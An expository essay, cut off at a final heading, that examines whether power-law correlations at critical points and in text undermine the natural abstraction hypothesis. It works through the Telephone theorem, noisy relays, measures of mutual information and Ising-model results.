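# Power-law correlations at critical points and in natural language: do distant regions still share only compact summaries?

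## The claim that distant parts of a system share only a compact summary

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why high-level concepts work. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that in most of the physical world, the information one region carries about distant regions fits into a summary far shorter than a full description of the region. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The usual explanation is that influence travels through many local steps, each of which adds noise, so almost every detail is lost on the way.

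That explanation suggests exponential decay, in which each extra unit of distance multiplies the remaining correlation by the same factor below one. At a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, correlations instead fall as a power law, so doubling the distance multiplies them by a fixed factor, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Researchers have found similarly slow decay in written text. Whether this slow decay is evidence against the hypothesis depends on exactly what the hypothesis claims about distance, and stating that claim requires a few definitions from information theory.

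### Mutual information, screening off and Markov blankets

The mutual information I(X;Y) between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X (the uncertainty about X, in bits) and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once one knows Y. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero if and only if they are independent. For example, a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. If a friend misreports the result 5% of the time, the report leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.71 bits about the flip.

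Two variables often depend on each other only through a third. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears, so shoe size and vocabulary are approximately conditionally independent given age. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z)P(Y|Z), or equivalently when the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

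Philosophers and statisticians describe this relation by saying that Z "screens off" X from Y. If someone photocopies a letter and then photocopies the copy, anyone who has the first copy learns nothing more about the second by looking at the original. The first copy therefore screens off the original from the second. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each variable screens off everything before it from everything after it.

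A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off everything inside it from everything outside. Wentworth's example, in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), is a box that someone closes at one time and opens later. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened. He draws a blanket as a cut through a causal graph, treating each arrow as a message from cause to effect. Textbooks usually define a variable's blanket as its parents, its children and its children's other parents. When a reader asked how the two definitions fit together, Wentworth answered that they are equivalent, because the arrows that cross a boundary around the variable and its children carry the values of those same variables. Claiming that M is a blanket between A and B means claiming that M contains every channel through which A and B can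 depend on each other.

### The natural abstraction claim

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" can represent the information relevant far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth was interested in the hypothesis because, if it holds, translating between human concepts and those of a machine-learning system should be much easier. Power-law correlations bear directly on abstractability because it is the claim that involves distance.

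His examples are physical. An electrical engineer replaces the molecules of a resistor with the rule V = IR, and this works because, given the rule, the jostling of molecules in one component is independent of the jostling in a component elsewhere on the board. For a box of elastically bouncing balls, the summary is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume. The summary in these cases has a fixed size, so the box needs only those three numbers however many balls it holds. The general statement is weaker, because "much lower-dimensional than the system" permits a summary that grows with the region, as long as it stays small in comparison. Much later confusion comes from mixing up the two claims.

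Wentworth presents abstractability as a claim about the world that needs testing. In a discussion of the project, he compared information at a distance to the conservation of energy: people write the equations, but energy is conserved whether or not anyone is looking. The claim still leaves some freedom, because someone has to choose how to divide the world into parts before asking what distant parts share. In slides on the Topos Institute's website, Wentworth describes it as an empirical finding that we can choose the parts so that the summaries are low-dimensional.

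Researchers disagree about how much that choice matters. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), an outside review of the programme, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan give the example of two particles that always sit on the same side of zero. The particles' positions share information, but the shared information can disappear if we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. Wentworth replied that the locality of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing the world over others. That seems right for spins on a lattice or words in a line, where the parts already have positions.

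Jenner and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning for why most detail fails to reach distant parts of a system. Interactions are local, so information that turns up in many places must have passed through many layers in between. Most transmission is noisy, so each layer loses some of that information. Chaos makes this loss happen "quite quickly", so the distances need only be moderately long. In their example of a mouse running from a cat, the cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, but information about the movements of individual hairs is lost before it could affect the mouse in any way the mouse could predict.

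The word "quickly" carries a lot of weight in that argument, and it has no counterpart in the mathematics that Wentworth offered in support.

### The Telephone theorem

The Telephone theorem describes what happens to information about a starting point as it passes outward through successive layers. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line.

The air around a toaster can be divided into nested shells. M₀ is the state of the toaster, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are the states of the successive shells. Physics is local, so nothing gets from the toaster to the third shell without passing through the second. Each shell is a Markov blanket, and the sequence M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … is a Markov chain. The layers can also be moments in time, with M₀, M₁ and M₂ as successive snapshots of all the molecules in a box of gas.

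Information about M₀ cannot increase along such a chain. To see why, ask how much Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ jointly reveal about M₀. Since Mₙ screens off M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, the pair reveals no more than Mₙ does alone. It also reveals whatever Mₙ₊₁ does, plus anything that Mₙ can add. Setting the two accounts equal gives

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the loss at step n, which is the information about M₀ that the earlier layer contains and the next layer lacks. Mutual information with M₀ never rises from one layer to the next and never falls below zero, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit. The losses must therefore shrink towards zero.

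Now suppose that at some step the loss is exactly zero. Then Mₙ₊₁ screens off M₀ from Mₙ, just as Mₙ already screened off M₀ from Mₙ₊₁. Someone who knows both layers could discard either one without changing what they believe about M₀, and therefore

P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁).

These two expressions are posteriors, the probabilities to assign to the possible values of M₀ after seeing a given layer. The left one depends only on layer n and the right one only on layer n + 1, yet the two must always be equal, however else the layers differ. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint and writes it fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). If every player in the game garbles the words but keeps the number of syllables, the number of syllables is a constraint of this kind, and it is the only information about the original message that remains after many players. In the box of gas, the constraints are conserved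 quantities such as energy and the number of molecules.

Lang worked through the exact version in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. For variables with finitely many values, two successive layers carry equal information about M₀ if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁, one of each layer, whose values agree with probability one and which each keep everything their layer reveals about M₀. Each function can always be the posterior distribution of M₀ given its layer.

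The theorem concerns the limit, and the losses may never reach zero. In the form that Jenner and colleagues proved, the posteriors P(M₀|Mₙ) converge in probability to some limiting random variable as n grows, but they need not ever coincide. Wentworth gave an example, with pieces of string copied down a branching tree, in which information survives forever although no two layers match exactly. His summary in the September 2021 project update was blunter: "all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". This is a fair description of the limit if "perfectly conserved" includes constraints that hold more and more nearly but never exactly.

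One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* objected that information often comes back after being lost. A listener who misses a remark can ask about it a week later, and a thinker can have an insight, forget it, have it again and then write a book. The inequality above is a theorem, so any apparent exception must come from a faulty choice of layers. If the speaker still remembers the remark, the blanket must include the speaker's memory, and a layer containing only the listener's memory is not a blanket. The objection does show that a blanket may have to include a lot, so we shouldn't assume that whatever passes through it is small.

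### A noisy relay

The simplest case to work out in full is a relay of one bit. The original bit, M₀, is a fair coin flip. Each station flips the bit it receives with probability 5% and otherwise passes it on unchanged. If we code the two values as +1 and −1, each station multiplies the correlation with M₀ by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. After n stations, the correlation is 0.9ⁿ, and the bit matches M₀ with probability (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2.

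After 10 steps the correlation is 0.35. The received bit is right 67% of the time and carries about 0.09 bits of information about the original. After 50 steps it is right 50.26% of the time and carries about 0.00002 bits. Once the correlation is small, the mutual information is close to 0.72 times its square, so it shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step and halves roughly every 3.3 steps. The posterior on M₀ approaches fifty-fifty whichever value arrives, so the constraint becomes trivial in the limit, with both sides equal to one half.

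The informal argument draws on this picture of rapid loss. Each station is quite reliable, yet a few dozen steps are enough to erase the message for practical purposes. Chaotic systems seem to make the case stronger. In the project update, Wentworth uses the example of a butterfly whose wing-flap redirects a hurricane. Because we are uncertain about every butterfly, we lose most of our long-term information about hurricanes. He found the theorem while trying to generalise that intuition from chaos.

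### What the theorem leaves open

The relay loses information quickly because it assumes that every step is equally noisy, which the theorem does not assume. Lang made this point in a comment titled *Uncharitable Summary*. He read the theorem as two claims: keeping the posterior is enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, which is close to a tautology, and information loss cannot continue forever. Wentworth's original proof treated the information as though it stabilised exactly at some point, but Lang noted that it may converge slowly without ever becoming constant.

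The decay can be as slow as one likes. For example, in a second relay, step n flips the bit with probability 1/(2n + 2), which is 25% at the first step, about 17% at the second, 12.5% at the third and just under 1% at the fiftieth. The correlation after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which is a power law. The table gives the mutual information with the original bit in each relay.

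| Steps | Constant relay (5% flips throughout) | Improving relay (flips ever rarer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 10 | 0.09 bits | 0.006 bits |
| 50 | 0.00002 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 100 | 0.0000000005 bits | 0.00007 bits |

The improving relay starts out much worse, but by step 100 it carries more than a hundred thousand times as much information as the other. The Telephone theorem holds for both relays, and in both the limit is zero. The theorem therefore does not distinguish exponential decay from a power law, and evidence of a power law does not contradict it. A system in space can act like an improving relay because shells grow as they move outward, and a larger shell has room for more copies of a message, which can reduce the effective noise.

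Two readers of *The Telephone Theorem* also raised this gap. One pointed out that light from a star crosses light years in what looks like a single hop. Wentworth replied that the light passes through many layers, and that it seems like one hop because each layer conserves the information almost perfectly. The other reader had noticed that a picture keeps losing detail as one walks away from it. That reader asked whether it would make more sense to say how far information travels, in orders of magnitude, than to say whether it reaches infinity, and for power laws it does.

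Distance in practice is always finite, and Jenner and colleagues argue that most interesting abstractions are found at finite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it is lost in the noise in another galaxy or at the heat death of the universe. An exact theory of the infinite limit would therefore discard the concept that motivated the example. The proof does give a modest result for finite distances. The losses at all steps add up to no more than the information present at the start, so if M₁ carries one bit about M₀, at most 100 steps can lose more than a hundredth of a bit each. But those steps could fall anywhere, so a chain could preserve the information through a million layers and lose it in the next ten.

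The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the summary, which is what abstractability is about. The function fₙ is a probability distribution over the possible values of M₀, and the theorem allows it to take any number of numbers to specify. If every layer copies the previous one perfectly, the theorem holds and the "summary" is the entire original message. Wentworth had written that, assuming his proofs held up, the claim about low-dimensional summaries was "basically proven", while noting that he had yet to address the dimension of the summary. Jenner and colleagues replied that low dimension was the content of the claim, so a proof that leaves it out cannot have nearly proved the claim. They are right about this. They still agree that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but think the reasons for believing so come from examples and intuition.

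The theorem also applies only to information about one fixed starting variable along one sequence of blankets. A region has neighbours on every side, and different features of it may matter in different directions. Wentworth listed this among his open problems in the project update. There are many possible sequences of blankets, each with its own features, and he did not know whether one could compress them all into something small.

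Wentworth accepted most of the criticism. In reply to Jenner and colleagues, he agreed that finite approximations were the right approach, and he later added that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. He also conceded that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much about the size of the summary. An intuition from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints imply low dimension in practice, which in hindsight he thought was "arguably not true in general at all". He had already been more cautious in his comments under *The Telephone Theorem* than in his summaries. In those comments he hoped to rule out high-dimensional correlations some other way, perhaps by showing that a system which conserves a lot of information in one direction can pass only a little across it. His later attempts to define abstractions no longer depend on a chain of blankets. They include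 the natural latent, a variable that screens off the parts of a system from one another and can be recovered redundantly from those parts.

The claim involves two separate quantities, how fast information fades with distance and how large a summary is needed to carry what remains, and the relays show that the first does not determine the second. In the improving relay, information fades as a power law, yet one bit is a complete summary at every distance. If a million independent coin flips are sent down the constant relay, information fades exponentially, and after 50 steps only about 19 bits out of the million remain. But those 19 bits are spread in tiny traces over all the bits that arrive, so no short summary can collect them. Each bit of a summary can carry at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, bits about the original message, so keeping even half of what survives takes a summary of some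 360,000 bits. For a magnet at its critical point or a page of prose, then, one has to ask about both the rate of fading and the size of the summary.

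## Four ways to measure how much distant parts share

Most reports of slow decay are about pairs, such as two spins (variables that point up or down, like tiny magnets), two letters or two words some distance apart. But the natural abstraction claim is about whole regions and the size of the summary that describes them. Four quantities are easy to confuse here, though they differ greatly in some sequences.

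### Pairs, blocks, halves and summaries

Two-point mutual information is the information that two single symbols at distance r share. It is the easiest of the four to estimate, because it only requires counting how often each pair of symbols occurs at that distance. Where it follows a power law, it decays as r^(−α). The argument that noise soon erases most details is about how fast information fades, and two-point mutual information is the usual measure of that.

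Separated-block mutual information is the information shared by two blocks of length ℓ with a gap r between them. It includes patterns that no single pair of symbols shows. If one block stays fixed while the other moves away, this resembles the setup of the Telephone theorem, which describes what information about a fixed starting point remains far from it.

Bipartite mutual information is the information shared by two adjacent halves of a sequence, each of length N. Two-point information usually falls as the distance r grows, whereas bipartite information, which involves no distance, rises or levels off as N grows. Where it follows a power law, it has the form N^β. It matters to anything that reads a sequence in order, because whatever the reader will need from the first half has to fit in its memory at the midpoint.

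Abstractability is a claim about the fourth quantity, the size of the smallest sufficient summary. A summary of the past is sufficient if it keeps all the information the past contains about the future. The smallest one groups all pasts that lead to the same predictions and records only which group occurred. Its size in bits is the entropy of that record. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) traces the idea to Peter Grassberger, who called it "true measure complexity", and to James Crutchfield and Karl Young, who called it "statistical complexity". The same definition works for regions in space, with one region as the "past" and a distant one as the "future".

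The mutual information between past and future sets a minimum size for a sufficient summary, but no maximum. Once such a summary is known, the rest of the past adds no information about the future, so the past and future cannot share more bits than the summary contains.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a switch has a 5% chance of flipping each minute, and a camera reports its position every minute but is wrong 1% of the time. Past reports bear on future reports only through the switch's current position, so past and future reports share at most one bit. The best forecast uses the probability that the switch is up, given all the reports so far. At these rates, every history of reports leads to a different probability, so an exact summary must distinguish every history, and its size in bits grows in proportion to the length of the record. But rounding the probability to a few digits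 makes the forecast almost no less accurate.

Bialek and colleagues note that usually no compression keeps all the predictive information, and that shorter summaries keep less of it. A useful claim about compactness should therefore allow a small loss.

### Slow decay with a very small summary

*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models that read long texts, gives a simple case where two-point information is misleading. One symbol is chosen at random from a vocabulary of M symbols and repeated for the whole sequence. Any two positions share log₂ M bits, however far apart they are, or about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet that one symbol completely summarizes any stretch, however long, so the bipartite information is also log₂ M bits at every length.

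The first symbol determines the last here, so Chen and colleagues seem slightly off in saying that the two-point measure wrongly suggests strong long-range dependence. The measure correctly detects that distant parts are dependent, but it doesn't show that every pair shares the same few bits.

A coin of unknown bias is a less extreme example. Suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first toss. Seeing one toss land heads raises the probability of heads on any other toss from 1/2 to 2/3, whether the other toss comes next or a million tosses later. Any two tosses therefore share about 0.08 bits at every distance. The tosses are independent given the bias, so all their dependence comes from one hidden number. Predicting later tosses requires only the frequency of heads and the number of tosses so far.

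Longer runs give a more precise estimate of the bias, so the shared information grows, but very slowly. Two adjacent runs of 1,000 tosses share about 3.9 bits, and two runs of a million share about 8.9. Recording the exact number of heads takes about 10 bits for 1,000 tosses and 20 for a million. This is about twice as many bits as needed, because the last digits of the count mostly reflect chance.

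Two-point information can also understate how much two regions share. Suppose one region contains 2,000 fair coin flips, divided into 1,000 pairs, and a distant region contains 1,000 bits, each recording whether the two flips in one pair match. Any single flip is independent of any single bit in the distant region, so the two-point information between the regions is exactly zero. But the regions share 1,000 bits, and no short summary of the first could predict the second. Neither slow decay in two-point information nor a value of zero is therefore enough to determine how large a summary the regions share.

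### Two Gaussian sequences with the same decay

In these examples the two-point information either never decays or is always zero. Chen and colleagues also built two families of sequences in which it decays as a power law, as it does in text. The two-point information between the ends of the sequence decays identically in both families, but the bipartite information grows as a power of the length in one and only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

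The construction builds Gaussian (bell-curve) variables in layers. The first layer starts with four independent variables of variance one. A fixed 4 × 4 matrix mixes them into four new variables, each a weighted sum of the originals. In each sum, three weights have size √5/4, with various signs, and the fourth has size 1/4. The squared weights add up to one, so each new variable still has variance one. Any two new variables have a correlation of −1/4.

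Each later layer makes the sequence four times longer. In what we call the three-copy family, a layer starts with three independent copies of the previous layer's sequence and a fourth sequence of fresh random numbers. The same matrix mixes the four values at each position into four new ones, and these groups of four, placed one after another, form the new sequence. The one-copy family works the same way but starts with one copy and three sequences of fresh random numbers. In a last step, Chen and colleagues adjust the correlation between the end of each group and the start of the next, because the variables would otherwise form a pure tree with no natural order along a line. Eight layers give a sequence of 65,536 variables.

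The matrix shows that the correlation between the first and last variables shrinks by the same factor in both families each time the length quadruples. In the one-copy family, it is 5/16 of its value in the previous layer. In the three-copy family, each copy contributes 5/16 of the old correlation, but one contribution has the opposite sign to the other two, so two cancel and leave 5/16 again, apart from the sign. For weak correlations, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so it falls to about a tenth with each quadrupling, which gives α ≈ 1.7.

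The cancellation hides information from this pair of variables but doesn't destroy it, because someone who has all four values in a group can undo the mixing and recover all three copies. Cutting the sequence in half also cuts each copy in half, so the halves share three times as much information as they did one layer earlier, apart from any effect of the last step at the cut. Tripling each time the length quadruples gives a power law with β = log 3/log 4 ≈ 0.79. In the one-copy family, the shared information doesn't multiply, and only the last step can add to it. If that step added a roughly fixed amount per quadrupling, the growth would be logarithmic, as Chen and colleagues report.

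In this example, the families have the same two-point information between the ends of the sequence, but not between every pair of variables. When two variables are in matching places within their groups, the three copies all contribute with the same sign, so the correlation between the variables is 15/16 of the old one, compared with 5/16 in the one-copy family. The families have to differ somewhere, because the means, variances and pairwise correlations of a set of Gaussian variables determine everything about it. The example therefore shows that one decay exponent does not determine how much two halves share. It does not show that pairwise correlations leave information out, though the matching flips above do.

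In a later conference abstract, *Mutual Information Scaling Law for Long-Context Language Modeling*, Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that power-law growth of bipartite information in text "reveals that multi-token correlations cannot be decomposed into two-point interactions". Text may well have such correlations, but power-law growth alone does not establish this, because their own three-copy family also has power-law growth and its pairwise correlations determine it completely.

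### What the growth of shared information reveals

Bialek and colleagues had already classified sequences by how this shared information grows. They call the information that a past of length N carries about the future "predictive information", and they calculate it from entropy. Let S(N) be the entropy of a stretch of N symbols. For long stretches, each extra symbol adds roughly the same amount of fresh uncertainty, S₀, so we can write

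S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N),

where S₁ grows more slowly than N. Two adjacent stretches of lengths N and N′ share S(N) + S(N′) − S(N + N′) bits. The parts proportional to length cancel, so only S₁ contributes. If the future is infinitely long, the predictive information is exactly S₁(N).

They illustrated this with three simulated chains of a billion spins each. In the first, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a constant strength, and in the second, that strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, every spin could influence every other, with strengths that tended to weaken with distance and also changed every 400,000 spins. The total entropy looked much the same in all three chains and was nearly linear. After they subtracted the linear part, the remainder was constant for the first chain, logarithmic for the second and a power law for the third.

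Bounded growth means that a limited amount of memory is enough to predict what comes next. In the chain with constant strength, only the last spin helps predict the next one. A perfectly periodic sequence requires only the current phase. The switch and camera also belong in this class if we allow a little rounding.

Logarithmic growth typically means that a sequence has a fixed set of unknown numbers to learn. In the second chain, seeing more spins improves the estimate of the current strength. In general, a sequence with K unknown parameters has predictive information of about (K/2) log₂ N bits, and the unknown coin is the case K = 1. The typical error in estimating a parameter shrinks as 1/√N, so the number of values one can tell apart grows as √N, and naming one of them takes (1/2) log₂ N bits. Each doubling of the data therefore adds half a bit per parameter.

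A power law means that the number of relevant quantities grows with the length of the record. In the third chain, longer records reveal weaker influences over longer distances, so there is always something new to estimate. Bialek and colleagues worked out one such case in full, where the task is to learn a smooth probability curve from samples without assuming a formula for it. With N samples, the number of separate bins in which one can estimate the curve's height grows as √N, and so does the predictive information.

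These growth laws do not show whether predictability comes from unknown parameters or from direct long-range influences, because predictive information treats the two the same way, as Bialek and colleagues point out. In their example, a line of spins all influence one another at long range. Under some conditions, the same spins can be described as responding independently to a single unknown field that is constant along the line. The spins then resemble tosses of the unknown coin, with the field as the bias. This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis because it shows that long-range dependence can sometimes be explained by a single hidden quantity, given which the parts are independent.

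### Three meanings of "compact"

A "compact" summary can mean one whose size stays fixed as the region grows, one that grows slowly (say, no faster than the logarithm of the region's size), or only one whose size approaches zero as a fraction of the region's size. The table shows which growth laws satisfy each meaning when the summary is measured in bits and a small loss is allowed.

| Size of summary for a region of N symbols | Fixed size? | Slowly growing? | Vanishing fraction? | Example |
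|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | One symbol repeated throughout |
| Logarithmic | No in bits; yes if one counts parameters | Yes | Yes | Coin of unknown bias |
| N^β, with β between 0 and 1 | No | No | Yes | Smooth curve learned from samples |
| Linear | No | No | No | Random string that is copied out in full elsewhere |

If we know only the mutual information, only the table's "no" entries for that growth law apply to the summary, because the summary may be larger than the information it contains.

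The logarithmic row is ambiguous because physicists usually measure a summary's size by how many numbers it contains, while information theorists count bits. Wentworth's summary of a box of bouncing balls always has three numbers, but it takes more bits for a bigger box because the number of balls has more digits. This growth is harmless, so it seems fair to treat such a summary as fixed in the sense he intended.

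A summary that grows as a power of the region's size N becomes much larger than one that grows logarithmically. For a region of a million symbols, log₂ N is about 20, N^0.5 is 1,000 and N^0.8 is about 63,000. If a summary starts at one bit for one symbol and grows as N^0.8, it is 6% of the size of a million-symbol region and falls to 1% only when the region reaches ten billion symbols. The fraction does approach zero as the region grows, but calling such a summary compact is very different from saying that three numbers are enough.

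The vanishing-fraction version is also weak because it is true of every stationary sequence (one whose statistics are the same everywhere along it). S₁ grows more slowly than N in any such sequence, whether correlations decay exponentially, as a power law or not at all. Bialek and colleagues conclude that most of what we observe is irrelevant to predicting the future. So abstractability would tell us little about the world if it claimed only that the information a region shares with the rest of the sequence is a vanishing fraction of the region's length. To tell us more, the claim has to be about the size of the summary or a slower rate of growth.

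### What a gap removes

Bipartite information is also a flawed measure of what distant parts share because its two halves touch. The last symbol of one half is next to the first symbol of the other, so any short-range dependence across the boundary counts in full.

If we write out the bit at every station of the constant relay as one long sequence, any two adjacent halves share 0.71 bits, however long they are. All of this comes from the two symbols where the halves meet. Separating the halves by 50 steps removes almost all of it, so the bipartite figure doesn't measure what distant parts share.

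Short-range links can shift the bipartite information only by a bounded amount. Bialek and colleagues argue that changes to the local details of a sequence affect the constant part of S₁ but not the part that grows without limit. Removing g symbols from the edge of one half, which leaves a gap between the halves, can reduce the shared information by at most the number of bits those symbols could hold. For 100 symbols from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the limit is about 475 bits. So if bipartite information grows without limit as the blocks get longer, the information they share across a fixed gap does too.

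Widening the gap along with the blocks can make much more difference, and this is the case that matters for distant regions. If each doubling of N adds one bit, and that bit comes from links about as long as N, two adjacent halves of a million symbols share about 20 bits. A gap of 1,000 symbols removes the shorter links and leaves about 10 bits, and a gap as long as the blocks leaves about one. For the unknown coin, bipartite information also grows logarithmically, but a gap of any length removes none of it, because every toss depends on the same bias.

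## What distant regions share at a critical point

The Ising model is a simplified magnet in which each site of a lattice holds a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(KS), where S is the sum of the products of the two spins in each neighbouring pair and K is the strength of their interaction divided by the temperature. Heating the magnet makes K smaller, so the spins point more randomly, and cooling it makes neighbours agree more often. Only neighbours interact, so distant spins can depend on each other only through the spins between them. The argument for natural abstractions makes the same assumption, and the Ising model is simple enough that physicists can calculate how fast the dependence fades with distance.

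The one-dimensional Ising model is the constant relay again. Each step along the chain multiplies the correlation by tanh K, so spins r sites apart have correlation (tanh K)^r. A 5% flip rate corresponds to K ≈ 1.47. The correlation length ξ, the distance over which the correlation falls by a factor of e, is then about 9.5 sites. Cooling the chain increases ξ, but ξ stays finite at every temperature above absolute zero.

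### From exponential to power-law decay

In two dimensions, many paths connect any two spins, and the number of paths grows with distance. On a square lattice, this growth offsets the noise along each path once K reaches the critical point, ln(1 + √2)/2, or about 0.4407. Most spins point the same way below the critical temperature, and about half point each way above it.

Above the critical temperature, correlations decay exponentially at long distances, but the correlation length ξ grows without limit as the magnet cools towards the critical point. Along the rows of the lattice, the exact formula is 1/ξ = ln(coth K) − 2K, which gives 6 sites at 10% above the critical temperature, 57 sites at 1% above and about 570 sites at 0.1% above. Spins closer together than ξ behave much as they would at the critical point, and correlations decay exponentially beyond that distance.

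At the critical temperature the correlation length ξ is infinite, and two spins at distance r have a correlation of about 0.70 r^(−1/4). The formula is accurate even for neighbours, whose exact correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.707. As in the relays, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation when the correlation is weak, so the two-point mutual information falls as r^(−1/2). The table compares this decay with that of the one-dimensional relay.

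| Distance | One-dimensional chain (5% flips) | Two-dimensional lattice at the critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 10 | 0.09 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 100 | 0.0000000005 bits | 0.036 bits |
| 10,000 | less than 10^(−900) bits | 0.0036 bits |

A power law has no characteristic length, and neither do pictures of the magnet at the critical temperature. The lecture notes *Universality and the Renormalisation Group Theory of Critical Phenomena* divide simulated magnets into square blocks of side L, replace each block with the average of its spins, and shrink the picture until each block is the size of an original site. For a magnet above the critical temperature with correlation length ξ ≈ 6, blocks of side 8 already look like random noise. At the critical temperature, the pictures for L = 4 and L = 8 are statistically almost identical, apart from a loss of contrast.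 The typical block average shrinks as L^(−1/8), which also explains the exponent in the correlation. Two spins at distance r tend to agree only to the extent that both follow the average of a patch of size r, so their correlation is roughly the square of r^(−1/8), or r^(−1/4).

The same notes compare this magnet with one whose spins can take three values, −1, 0 and 1. The second magnet has a critical temperature about 30% lower and looks different up close, but its block averages converge to the same pattern. The density of a simulated fluid at its critical point also converges to this pattern. Even with power-law correlations, the statistics of large blocks don't depend on how many values a spin can take. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only in part, because the result is about the rules of the model. The particular arrangement of spins in one region could still carry a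 great deal of information about another.

### The Telephone theorem at the critical point

If we draw larger and larger closed rings of spins around a single spin, each ring is a Markov blanket for everything inside it. The Telephone theorem therefore applies, and the information that the rings carry about the central spin must approach a limit. At the critical temperature this limit is zero, as it is for the constant relay. (Below the critical temperature it isn't, because even a distant ring shows which way most of the magnet points.)

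The information falls to zero slowly. Each doubling of distance leaves 2^(−1/2), or about 71%, of the information that one distant spin carries about the central one. A whole ring loses less because it contains many spins. If every spin in a ring of radius r points up, the central spin has an average of about r^(−1/8), and no other arrangement of the ring gives an average further from zero. The ring's information about the central spin is therefore at most about the square of this, r^(−1/4). It is also at least about r^(−1/4), because the average of a distant block of side r has a correlation of about r^(−1/8) with the central spin, and the ring must carry at least as much information about that spin as anything outside the ring does. Each doubling of the radius therefore leaves about 84% of the ring's information.

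Ten million sites would span a few millimetres of a real crystal. Over that distance, the information in the ring falls by a factor of roughly 56. In the constant relay, information falls by the same factor in about 19 steps. Wentworth's phrase "completely lost in the long run" is true of the critical magnet only in the limit of infinite distance.

In a critical magnet, information about a block of fixed size declines slowly with distance. But if two blocks grow in proportion to the distance between them, the information they share stays the same, because at the critical point it depends only on the ratio of distance to block size, provided both are much larger than the lattice spacing. This result is consistent with the Telephone theorem, which follows information about one fixed variable. The case of growing blocks matters for the hypothesis because people usually ask about larger things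 at larger distances.

### A boundary that screens off its inside at every temperature

The rings also provide an exact summary. No interaction crosses a closed ring, so once its spins are known, the spins inside give no further information about those outside. This holds at any temperature, including at the critical point.

*Area laws in quantum systems* (Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues, 2007) uses this property to prove an area law for mutual information. In a classical system at thermal equilibrium with finite-range interactions, two regions share exactly as much information as the parts of them that touch. This is at most the number of boundary sites times log₂ d, where d is the number of values each site can take. A square block with sides of 1,000 spins contains a million spins, but only 3,996 lie on its edge. The block therefore shares at most 3,996 bits with the rest of the lattice,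 and its edge is a sufficient summary.

The edge is a compact summary only in the weakest of the three senses. For a block of N spins in two dimensions, the edge grows as N^(1/2), so it keeps growing even as it becomes a vanishing fraction of the block. In three dimensions it grows as N^(2/3). Local interactions are enough to guarantee exact screening, even when correlations decay slowly, but we can infer little from this about how few numbers matter far away.

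The amount of shared information is well below the ceiling. Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010), in *Mutual information in classical spin models*, rolled the lattice into a long cylinder, 32 or 64 sites around, and calculated the information shared by its two halves. At very high temperatures the halves share nothing, and near absolute zero they share one bit, which is whether all the spins point up or down. They found the maximum well inside the high-temperature phase rather than at the critical point, where the correlation length diverges. This held for both Ising spins and related models with more values per site.

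Lau and Grassberger (2012), in *Information theoretic aspects of the two-dimensional Ising model*, confirmed this with more precise calculations on cylinders up to about 30 sites around. They estimated that for very wide cylinders, the information shared between the halves peaks at 0.134 bits per boundary site, at a temperature about 6% above critical. Their entropy figures imply about 0.102 bits per boundary site at the critical temperature. Two halves separated by a cut 1,000 sites long would therefore share about 102 bits at the critical temperature and 134 bits at the peak. The shared information per site stays finite at the critical temperature, but the slope of its curve against temperature appears to become infinite there.

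Wilms and colleagues suggest an explanation based on clusters of spins that flip together. At high temperatures the clusters are single spins, so a cut divides none of them, and at low temperatures it divides a single giant cluster. The number of divided clusters peaks in between, and in their simulations the peak is in the high-temperature phase. They offer this as an intuition and have no exact formula linking clusters to information. Whether or not the explanation is right, the numerical results show that most of the information crossing a cut comes from spins close to it. Power-law correlations make the dependence reach farther but don't increase the total.

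### Why the logarithmic law belongs to chains

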